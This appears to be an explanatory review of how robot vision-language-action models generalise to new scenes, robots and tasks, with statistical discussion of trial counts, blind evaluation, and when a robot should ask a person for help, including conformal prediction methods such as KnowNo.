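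New starting positions for the objects were hard for both models, especially with two arms, where success fell by 40.9% for ACT and 51.4% for π0.5. Larger objects often made a task easier. A bigger banana, for example, was easier to scoop up.

A new camera view reduced performance less on wheeled robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) fine-tuned five models to drive a simulated robot from instructions such as "navigate to the cone". The best model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, kept its success rate above roughly 70% with new scenes, camera views, starting poses and target positions. One likely reason is that driving up to a cone requires much less precision than grasping a cup.

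The models had more trouble when the instructed task changed. None could reliably drive a distance or turn through an angle that was absent from the training data, and all struggled with new kinds of target object. Only π0.5 showed any ability to visit familiar objects in a new order, and it did not always finish the sequence. None showed clear signs of remembering where an object was after it left the camera's view.

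Extra sensors did not always help. In an obstacle-avoidance task, GR00T's success rose from 8% with a colour camera to 30% with a depth camera added and 58% with a laser scanner as well. π0.5 rose from 15% to 30% with depth, then fell to 8% with the scanner. GR00T also came to depend on the scanner, and often crashed or stopped early when the researchers masked the scanner's readings.

### Where in a long task the damage occurs

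A success rate does not distinguish between a robot that never gets started and one that fails at the last step. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides long kitchen tasks into milestones to measure how far the robot gets. The milestones for soaking a pan, for instance, are putting the pan in the sink, adding the sponge and turning on the water.

The tests used GR00T N1.5, an earlier model in the same series, on the four of 16 tasks that it completed in at least 12 of 20 unchanged rollouts. Two other models did too poorly in the same kitchens to be worth testing further. The 1,040 rollouts were divided into matched sets. Within each set, the scene, starting state and random seed stayed the same, and only the chosen condition differed. The success rate in the unchanged rollouts was 73.8%.

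| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Robot base displaced and turned | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Outside camera turned | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Dimmer light | 72.5% | 76.2% | 71.3% |

The matched rollouts also reveal changes that the averages conceal. If $N_{S\to F}$ counts successes that became failures, $N_{F\to S}$ counts failures that became successes, and $N$ is the number of pairs, the fall in the success rate is

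$$\Delta \mathrm{SR} = \frac{N_{S\to F} - N_{F\to S}}{N}.$$

When the camera was turned by up to 2 degrees, four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the average success rate did not change. In the dimmest light, 18 of 80 outcomes changed, although the success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Many rollouts seem close enough to failure that a small difference can change the outcome, so it is hard for a supervisor to know from the conditions alone which attempts will need help.

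Stronger blur made the robot fail earlier. Among rollouts that had succeeded with sharp images, 8 of the 22 new failures under mild blur came before the first milestone, compared with 26 of 44 under medium blur and all 59 under strong blur. At that level of blur, the policy apparently could not see well enough to begin, so rescuing it halfway through would not have helped for long.

Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees lowered the overall success rate by 18.8 points, the same as mild blur, but only 4 of the 21 new failures came before the first milestone. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that equal drops in success can come from failures at different stages. However, the comparison with mild blur rests on a difference of four rollouts, which could easily be due to chance.

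With the camera turned, the robot completed every milestone but the last in most of its failed attempts at two of the four tasks, including soaking the pan. Small errors may have built up, or the last step may need a more accurate view than the earlier ones. The milestones show how far the robot got, but the mistake that stopped it may have happened earlier.

### Several changes at once

Xiao and colleagues first tested two VLAs, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, on 18 simulated scenarios by changing one condition at a time, although real kitchens rarely change in only one respect. The models retained an average of 13.6% of their original performance with the worst starting poses, and 30.4% with the worst random errors added to the robot's movements. They retained at least 91.7% when diffuse light changed.

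Xiao and colleagues then tested combinations of changes on all 12 models in 270 scenarios, with 50 rollouts per scenario. Combining new starting poses with movement errors left the models with 16.5% of their original performance on average. Four changes affecting both the spatial arrangement and the movements left 8.5%, and eight changes that also affected the images left 2.9%. These figures describe very bad conditions rather than typical ones, because the combinations were chosen for severely reducing the performance of both models used in the first stage.

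Even without such disturbances, new tasks were difficult. The 12 models averaged 32.9% on new versions of the kinds of task in LIBERO and 7.2% on tasks with unfamiliar objects, layouts, instructions or combinations of steps. π0.5 did far better than the rest, at 64.1% and 45.5%, while no other model exceeded 14.8% on the unfamiliar tasks. SimpleVLA-RL, whose reported score on LIBERO was 99.1%, averaged 12.3% and 0.9%.

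### How well simulation predicts real robots

Developers often fine-tune the tested policies on a small simulated dataset, which may weaken abilities the policies had after pre-training. A model that sees only ten instructions during fine-tuning might well stop responding to differences in wording. Failures in these tests therefore do not show what the original model could do. But a company that adapts a model to its own robot with a few hundred demonstrations may weaken it in the same way.

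Some of the tests are also harsher than ordinary use. A kitchen robot is unlikely to receive random letters as an instruction or have its cameras blacked out, but such tests help show what a policy relies on. Other changes are quite ordinary. In tests by Wang and colleagues, turning a camera by up to 6 degrees lowered performance by 18.8 points, and shifting the base, typically by about 5 centimetres and 5 degrees, lowered it by 15.

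Simulated images and contacts also differ from real ones. To measure how much this matters, Morgan and colleagues recreated five of their one-armed tasks on a real robot. They trained ACT on 60 real demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials of each task under each of seven conditions, 700 trials in all. Across the 35 pairs of task and condition, simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in real ones ($R^2$ = 0.49).

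The simulation was better at predicting the relative effect of a change. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the rate for the unchanged task, the simulated and real results differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Some of that difference must be due to chance, because a success rate from 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 points.

This is reasonable evidence that the simulator can show which changes do more harm, but it comes from one small policy without pre-training. The real trials covered object size, several changes of colour and a missing instruction, but not a moved camera or new object positions, which were among the most harmful changes in simulation.

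## Tests of new models on real robots in unfamiliar settings

On physical robots, the newest policies handle more novelty than simulated tests of fine-tuned models suggest. In 2025, π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It performed better in new homes as the number of training locations grew, and Black and colleagues found that with about 100 locations it did nearly as well as a model also trained on data from the test homes. An unfamiliar room no longer seemed to hurt performance much on chores the model had practised elsewhere. Later tests changed the instruction, the robot or the task as well as the room.

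### New rooms and instructions that go against habit

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions to tidy things away, open furniture or wipe up spills. They then measured the share of instructions that the robot carried out correctly. π0.7 scored high, well above π0.5 and its successor, π0.6.

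Scoring each instruction separately is more lenient than scoring the whole job. If a robot has a 90% chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, it will complete a job of six instructions only 53% of the time.

The models differed more on unusually worded requests than on plain ones. All of them could "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was much better at requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". It improved further with subgoal images, which show how the scene should look once the next step is done. A separate image generator creates them from the current camera images and the text of the step. Each image takes 1.25 seconds to create on four data-centre GPUs, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

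In two further tests, Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to do the opposite of what its training data contained. When robots in the data cleared a table, they put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers told π0.7 to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. They also asked it to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had collected data only for the other direction.

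These tests resemble the simulated ones in which VLAs fetched the usual object regardless of the instruction. The earlier π models struggled with both reversals, while π0.7 did much better. For the microwave task, however, π0.7 needed the subgoal images showing the plate in the fridge, apparently because the instruction alone was not enough to overcome the habit.

### Familiar tasks on a different robot

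Ai and colleagues next tested the model on tasks that its training data included only on other robots.

| Task | Robot in the training data | Test robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | All three π models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 well |
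| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 did far better than the others |
| Folding towels and shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

The UR5e is an industrial arm, longer and much heavier than the arms on the small robot. π0.7's training data included other tasks on the UR5e, but not folding laundry with it. Ai and colleagues describe the two-armed version as one of the rarest robots in their data.

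π0.7 had to move differently from the recorded demonstrations. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of the larger arms. In the bag task, the small robot had used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to fill it, but π0.7 completed the task with one arm.

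For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice across all robots, but none had folded a shirt with this one. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, with the same flat shirt and time limit as the model. An attempt counted as a success only if it received full marks for all three folds and for the final shape.

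| | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |

This result is impressive, but it is measured against people's first few attempts with an awkward machine, and the operators would presumably have improved with practice. It also matters for supervision, because a person skilled with one robot may not be able to rescue a task on another. If one of these operators had taken over the UR5e to rescue a fold, they might well have failed too.

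### What 20 or 50 trials can establish

The operators' success rate comes from only 30 attempts, and chance can easily move such a rate by 10 points. A confidence interval shows by how much. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat p = k/n$, the limits of the Wilson interval are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

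where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true success rate.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials might need rescuing anywhere from about once in 36 attempts to nearly once in three. One person could watch many robots at the lower rate but only a few at the higher rate. Fifty trials with the same success rate would narrow the range, but the failure rate could still be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

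Comparing two policies takes more trials still. Suppose one succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 14 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 24% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 80%, researchers need about 200 trials of each policy.

For the shirt-folding operators, 24 successes in 30 attempts would give an interval from 63% to 90%. The reported 80.6% does not match any whole number of successes in 30 attempts, though 25 in 31 would give it. The paper's text does not state how many attempts the model made. If it also made 30, the true difference between the model and the operators could be about 20 points in either direction. It is fair to call them "comparable", but the data do not show that they are equal.

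More trials in the same place do not solve the problem, because the formula applies only when the trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest. A hundred rollouts in one kitchen give a good estimate of performance there but little evidence about other kitchens. For a claim about kitchens in general, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of kitchens tested. By the same formula, a policy that worked well in four out of four randomly chosen kitchens could still fail in nearly half of all kitchens.

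### Tasks without training data

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on short tasks for which they had collected no robot data. It could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan. It did about equally well with and without subgoal images.

Without a coach, the model could not complete longer new tasks, which have several stages and can last up to five minutes. It partly succeeded at loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but only after a few failed attempts.

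Average scores can hide incomplete attempts. In the air fryer task, the robot earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. A robot that never closed the fryer could score 75% without ever completing the task.

It is hard to confirm that such a task is new. Physical Intelligence found two air fryer episodes in its own data, but their labels mentioned only moving the basket, once into the fryer and once to the left end of the counter, so a search for "load a sweet potato" would have missed both. All the related recordings the company found also looked quite different from what the robot did in the test.

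A search like this can find related data but can hardly rule them out. The model might have learned the useful skill from an episode with a drawer, which slides much like a fryer basket. The data also include web images and videos of people, in which nobody has labelled every appliance. Even with a complete list of what the data contain, researchers would have to decide how similar an episode must be before the task counts as seen.

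A dataset normally records which robot produced each episode, so it is much easier to verify that no laundry data came from the two-armed UR5e than that nothing in the data resembles using an air fryer. The laundry test is therefore better evidence of generalisation, although folding itself was a familiar task.

Developers must also keep recordings of earlier tests out of the training data. Physical Intelligence trains on recordings of robots running its own models, which could gradually make a new task familiar. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues excluded all autonomous recordings of the tasks they used to test generalisation from the training data.

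Another approach is to remove some of the data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on the short new tasks, so variety evidently mattered more than volume here. But the most varied data may also have contained the episodes most like the test tasks, so the experiment does not settle whether variety helps in general or just makes a close match more likely. Removing only the episodes with fryers, drawers and similar objects would test the sweet potato example more directly, but would require training another large model.

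### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind's recent results are mostly about dexterity. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot, including hands with 22 movable joints. According to gmagazine, the published success rates come from a single version of the model on three set-ups. Two use Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 with different hands, and the third is a Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

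eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* lists scores of 89.6% for precise insertion with the gripper, but 40% for sealing a ziplock bag with the humanoid hand and 36% for screwing in a light bulb. DeepMind acknowledges that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". eesel AI suggests that unscrewing is easier because it tolerates more error, while screwing in requires the hand to stay aligned as it turns. The hand and the gripper did different tasks on different robots, so the scores don't establish eesel AI's conclusion that the extra joints made fine work worse.

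In November 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 and compared it with an earlier model on more than 200 tasks. The scores below are from 智东西's Chinese news report on the release, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
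| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Luck is unlikely to explain these improvements. Even with only 20 trials per model, two equally good models would very rarely show a rise from 0% to 40%.

The seven tasks in the table are not typical of the 200, however. Across types of task, the success rate rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model, but on each of these seven it rose by more than 100%. They must be among the most improved tasks, so their results are a poor guide to the average task.

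The published scores also do not show how much of the improvement is generalisation, because they do not separate tasks that were in the training data from tasks that were not. The jump from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox could mean that the new model handles unfamiliar objects better, or that DeepMind added similar boxes to the training data. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the 200-task results as laboratory data, so those results do not test the model in unfamiliar homes or factories. The Mercedes-Benz pilot took place on working production lines, but after several weeks of post-training.

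Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* says that the model can complete tasks it was not trained on, but gives no success rate for them. The page for the later model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a 40% success rate at folding trousers unless the phrase refers only to the best tasks.

Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot's own computer, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind (2026) states in the model card that it learned faster than the previous version on robots that appeared only in post-training, and reached a much higher final success rate. Those robots were new to the pre-trained model but familiar by the time of the final test. π0.7, by contrast, was tested on folding shirts with the UR5e without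 any examples of that robot doing that task. Adapting from examples may be enough for a company that can record 200 demonstrations, but it does not help when a robot meets something that nobody has demonstrated.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 also has a mechanism that adjusts its movements during a task to avoid physical hazards. According to 智东西, the mechanism increased the rate of safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. It could help the robot handle layout changes, such as a pan left in its way, without further training.

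### Blind trials and outside evaluators

The developers of π0.7 and the Gemini models tested their own products. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* points out that the announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 contained no independent results. Developers choose the tasks, and even in good faith, staff who know which model is running may place the objects slightly more favourably or score a borderline fold more generously. When models differ by only a few percentage points, this could change which one scores higher.

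The Toyota Research Institute tried to remove such effects from its own tests. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) trained robot foundation policies on almost 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with policies trained on a single task. The comparison used about 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real trials were in random order, and the people running them did not know which policy was in control. The team used statistical tests to judge which differences were larger than chance would explain.

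After fine-tuning, the policies pre-trained on many tasks succeeded more often than the single-task ones and coped better with changed conditions. In demanding settings, they could learn a new task from a fifth to a third as much data. Performance also improved steadily as the pre-training data grew. These results support the pattern in the π0.5 and π0.7 results under stricter conditions, but the finding is narrower because the policies learned the "new" tasks, which were missing from pre-training, from demonstrations. The study shows that pre-training reduces the data needed to teach a policy a new task, not that it lets the policy do the task without being taught.

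Toyota's researchers still chose the tasks and worked in their own laboratories. In *RoboArena* (2025), outside evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and scenes, all using the same type of robot. They run two policies on each task without knowing which is which, then record which one did better.

A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer policy $A$ to policy $B$ at

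$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Two equally strong policies each win half the time. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, the fitted strengths provide evidence about how $A$ compares with $C$, even if nobody has compared them directly. Evaluators can therefore use different tasks and rooms, as long as both policies in a comparison face the same task in the same room.

The first study collected more than 600 comparisons among seven policies and found that these comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a central site. If 600 comparisons were spread evenly, each of the 21 possible pairs would have about 29. The preference rate for two equally good policies would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to separate policies of similar quality by direct comparison alone. But the ranking uses all the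 comparisons, and each policy would take part in about 170 of them.

This arrangement also makes it harder to prepare for the test. Developers cannot collect demonstrations in advance for a task that an evaluator invents that morning, though similar tasks may still be in the training data. The 2025 comparisons predate π0.7 and both new Gemini models, so they cannot confirm those models' scores.

A ranking also doesn't show how often a policy fails. The best of seven policies could win most of its comparisons and still fail in half of its rollouts. Someone deciding how many robots one person can supervise needs to know how often the chosen policy fails at the tasks in the building where the robots will work. Measuring that takes more than 20 local trials.

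## Theory: when a predicted failure justifies asking for help

A robot that is likely to fail should ask for help only if doing so would reduce the chance of failure enough to justify interrupting a person.

### The ask-or-continue rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout fails if the robot continues alone, $q$ the probability that it fails if a person steps in, $L$ the cost of a failure and $c$ the cost of interrupting the person. Continuing costs $pL$ on average and asking costs $qL + c$, so asking pays when

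$$(p - q)L > c.$$

Suppose that a failure costs 20 units and an interruption costs 2.

| Situation | $p$ | $q$ | Cost of continuing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stiff jar lid that is hard to open even by remote control | 0.6 | 0.55 | 12 | 13 | Continue |
| Two similar mugs, where a person can point out the right one | 0.2 | 0.02 | 4 | 2.4 | Ask |

The robot should ask about the mugs but not the jar, although it is three times as likely to fail with the jar. A failure predictor estimates only $p$, and any threshold on $p$ low enough to trigger a request about the mugs would also trigger one about the jar.

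*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses the same problem for two models, where a model that uses little compute can hand a case to one that uses more. Handing over every low-confidence case wastes effort wherever the second model does no better. A threshold on $p$ is enough if the benefit of help rises with $p$. For instance, if a person would prevent 80% of failures in every situation, then $q = 0.2p$ and the robot should ask whenever $p$ exceeds 0.125.

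Help can also make things worse. When Kwon and colleagues applied their one-sentence microwave correction every time, it spoiled more rollouts than it rescued. In that test, $p$ was 0.18 and $q$ was 0.24, so always asking for the correction would not be worthwhile even if giving it took no effort.

$q$ is harder to estimate than $p$, because each rollout shows what happened with help or without it, never both. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a help policy with a separate estimate for each case. The cost $c$ varies too. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets it high just after a question, then lowers it steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking twice in quick succession.

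### Asking too late or too early

Both probabilities change during a rollout. As a cup slides towards the edge of a counter, the failure becomes easier to predict but harder to prevent. $q$ should be the chance of failure from the moment the person takes control, which may be several seconds after the request. If $p$ is 0.95 but $q$ has reached 0.9, asking prevents 1 unit of expected loss but adds 2.

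Asking early has its own drawback, because many of the rollouts would have succeeded anyway. Suppose that 30% of rollouts fail and that help at the start would cut this to 5%. Asking every time costs an average of $2 + 0.05 \times 20 = 3$ units, compared with 6 for never asking. A robot that could wait for an unmistakable sign of failure would interrupt in only 30% of rollouts, at an average cost of

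$$0.3\,(2 + 20\,q_{\text{late}}),$$

where $q_{\text{late}}$ is the chance that a failing rollout still fails after the late request. Waiting is better if $q_{\text{late}}$ is below 0.4, which means that a person can still rescue more than 60% of the failing rollouts. If it is above 0.9, the late request is not worth making at all.

Pausing until a person arrives sometimes keeps $q$ from rising. A mug on the counter will still be there, but a pan on a hot stove may have burnt.

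### Different doubts need different help

$q$ also depends on the kind of help. In the illustration below, the penalty is 20 for a failure, 1 for a question, 4 for a takeover and 8 for abandoning the task. Without help, the robot has a 50% chance of failing in the first two cases and is certain to fail in the third. In the first case, either a question or a takeover reduces the risk to 5%. In the second, a takeover reduces it to 10%, but a question doesn't change it.

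| Source of doubt | Continue | Ask a question | Request a takeover | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction: "the mug", when there are two | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar scene: a tap of a new type | 10 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Beyond the hardware: a pot too heavy for the arm | 20 | 21 | 24 | 8 |

A perfect failure predictor would assign the same 50% chance of failure to the ambiguous instruction and the unfamiliar tap, although the robot should ask a question in the first case and hand over control in the second. Verbal guidance might get the robot past the tap with less human effort than a takeover, but only if the policy follows new instructions partway through a task, which OpenVLA often failed to do.

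Sometimes the robot can find the missing information without a person. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated failures with known causes, each with its own repair. Classifiers identified the cause of a failed grasp with 99% accuracy from force and gripper data, but only 55% from camera images. The simulated images do not show an object's weight or surface friction.

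Pathak and Krishna then calculated when a robot should ask about the cause instead of trusting its own diagnosis. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability $r$, the expected costs are

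$$\text{act: } 11 - 10r, \qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5r.$$

Asking is therefore better when $r$ is below about 0.59. If a question costs 6, the limit falls to 0.24, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask.

None of the six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested adjusted properly to the cost of asking. Three asked in every case, whatever the cost, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. When asking had a high cost, the best choice for four of the six was to read the force data first, which had a cost of 0.5. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and explicit costs, because the models' stated confidence did not indicate when they were right.

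### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction offers a way to use confidence scores that may be badly calibrated. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, provided that new cases resemble old ones. With 99 past examples and a 10% error level, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 examples for which someone has recorded the right answer.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. A high score means that the model found the right answer unlikely.
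3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. In a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every answer to which the model gives at least 30% confidence.

The reasoning depends only on ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the threshold. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, give the general rule for $n$ examples and error level $\alpha$, which is to take the $k$th smallest score, where

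$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few examples and the set must include every answer. A 10% error level needs at least 9 examples, and a 1% level needs at least 99.

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. The model does not have to be good, but a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

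The 90% is an average over all cases. If a fifth of cases are unfamiliar, and the set contains the right answer in 58% of those and 98% of the rest, the overall rate is still 90%. A supervisor who relies on the overall figure could badly overestimate the robot's reliability in unfamiliar cases, where it most needs help.

Tasks with many steps need a further precaution. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of including the right action, all ten would include it only 35% of the time. Feliren and colleagues therefore score a whole navigation route by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers all the steps together.

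Developers can set the threshold of a failure predictor in a similar way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest warning score from each successful rollout and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful rollouts would raise an alarm. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor will catch any particular share of failures or that a person could prevent them.

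### KnowNo and what followed

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person to clarify its next step. In its method, KnowNo, a language model planned the steps and a separate controller handled the movements.

For "place the bowl in the microwave", the language model first wrote four possible next steps, such as putting in the plastic bowl or the metal one. The program added a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and asked the model to choose one by letter. It used the probability of each letter as a confidence score and kept the options whose scores passed a threshold based on 400 labelled examples. If exactly one option remained, the robot carried it out. Otherwise, it showed the remaining options to a person, who chose one or stopped the robot if the right option was missing.

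Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation with blocks and bowls, using instructions that were vague about objects, numbers or positions. With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the alternatives. The main alternative added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reached a set level.

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the baselines. Two tests on real robots show what such a reduction meant in practice.

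| Test | Help with KnowNo | Help with the main alternative | Task success with KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 50 trials per method | 58% of steps | 72% of steps | 74% |
| Fetching and disposing of items in an office kitchen | 67% of trials | 81% of trials | 76% |

Both reductions are 14 percentage points. The robot still needed a lot of help, asking at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Frequent questions were to be expected because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Without help, the robot succeeded in only 38% of the sorting trials.

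KnowNo applies a single error level, set by the user, to every choice, so it does not weigh the harm of a failure against the disruption of a question in each case. A choice between two napkins and a choice between a plastic and a metal bowl can both leave two options, but a wrong choice could start a fire only in the second case. Under certain conditions, the method minimises the average number of options, but this does not minimise the total harm and disruption from failures and questions.

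Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extended the idea to robot teams in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*. They gave each robot its own set of options, so that a person could see which robot needed help. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the language model to produce smaller sets. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, requests for help fell to 9.7% of steps, from 12.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the success rate of the plans did not drop.

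Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, included the robot's movements in the decision about whether to ask for help. Their system samples ten possible action sequences from the policy, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. It then forms a conformal set from these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. The robot acts if one outcome remains, asks a question if several remain, and requests a physical correction if only "none of the above" remains.

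In a cup-placing test on a real arm, people intervened for an average of 6% of each rollout, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement between sampled actions triggered requests for help. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, which may understate the attention it takes. The policy was also small and had learned from 100 demonstrations, so the result is only indirect evidence about robot foundation policies.

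### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's success guarantee holds when new cases resemble the calibration cases, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

Unfamiliar conditions break the first premise, and the method works worst when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the threshold keeps options with at least 30% confidence. In a new kitchen, the model might give 90% to a wrong option and 5% to the right one. Only the wrong option would remain, so the robot would act without asking. If the model instead spread its confidence evenly over five options, none would reach 30% and the robot would ask.

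*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures the effect outside robotics, using data from the Covid-19 pandemic. With a 90% target, prediction sets contained the right answer between 83.6% and 99.9% of the time on validation data, but between 12% and 100% of the time on test data. Statistical tests detected a shift in every task but did not show which tasks would fall far below the target.

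Some shifts do less damage. When Wang and colleagues moved the CoFineLLM planners to a smaller grid with new objects, the plans were correct in 95.1% and 98.1% of cases, still above the 95% target, though the types of task and the available actions stayed the same. In Feliren and colleagues' tests, the share of routes with the right action in every set closely matched the target when calibration and test routes came from the same pool, but fell below it in new buildings.

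More varied calibration data can help. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, improved a failure predictor by adding rollouts with extra objects and reworded instructions to its calibration data. But developers have to anticipate which kinds of change matter. As with success rates, a guarantee for new kitchens would need a random sample of kitchens, not just many rollouts in one kitchen.

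The second premise, that the person chooses correctly, is doubtful whenever the person is tired, distracted or unable to see the problem. Suppose the right option is in the set in 90 of 100 cases, and the robot asks for help in 50 of those 90. If the person chooses correctly 80% of the time, the robot takes the right step in 40 of the cases where it asks and in the 40 where it acts alone, for a total of 80 instead of 90.

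The robot must also be able to interpret the answer. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, one model reached a final accuracy of 79% when replies named the cause in the robot's own terms, but only 54% when they implied it in everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two of the four models they tested this way lost little or no accuracy, so the value of asking depends on the model as well as the person.

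KnowNo's own kitchen test shows why the third premise matters. The plan was right in 87% of trials, just above the 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The method had no way to ask for help with a grasp that was likely to slip. This is a serious limitation for robot foundation policies, which often choose the right action but fail to carry it out. Yuan and colleagues relax the premise by checking the predicted results of actual movements, but their guarantee instead depends on accurate descriptions of those results.

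### Adjusting the threshold during use

Some methods do without the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the robot's caution after each decision. Let $\lambda_t$ be a setting that makes the robot bolder as it rises, $\ell_t$ the loss from the latest decision on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable average loss. The update is

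$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t),$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a success raises $\lambda$ by 0.01 and a failure lowers it by 0.09. The setting therefore stays level, on average, when one decision in ten fails.

After $t$ decisions, the average loss is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

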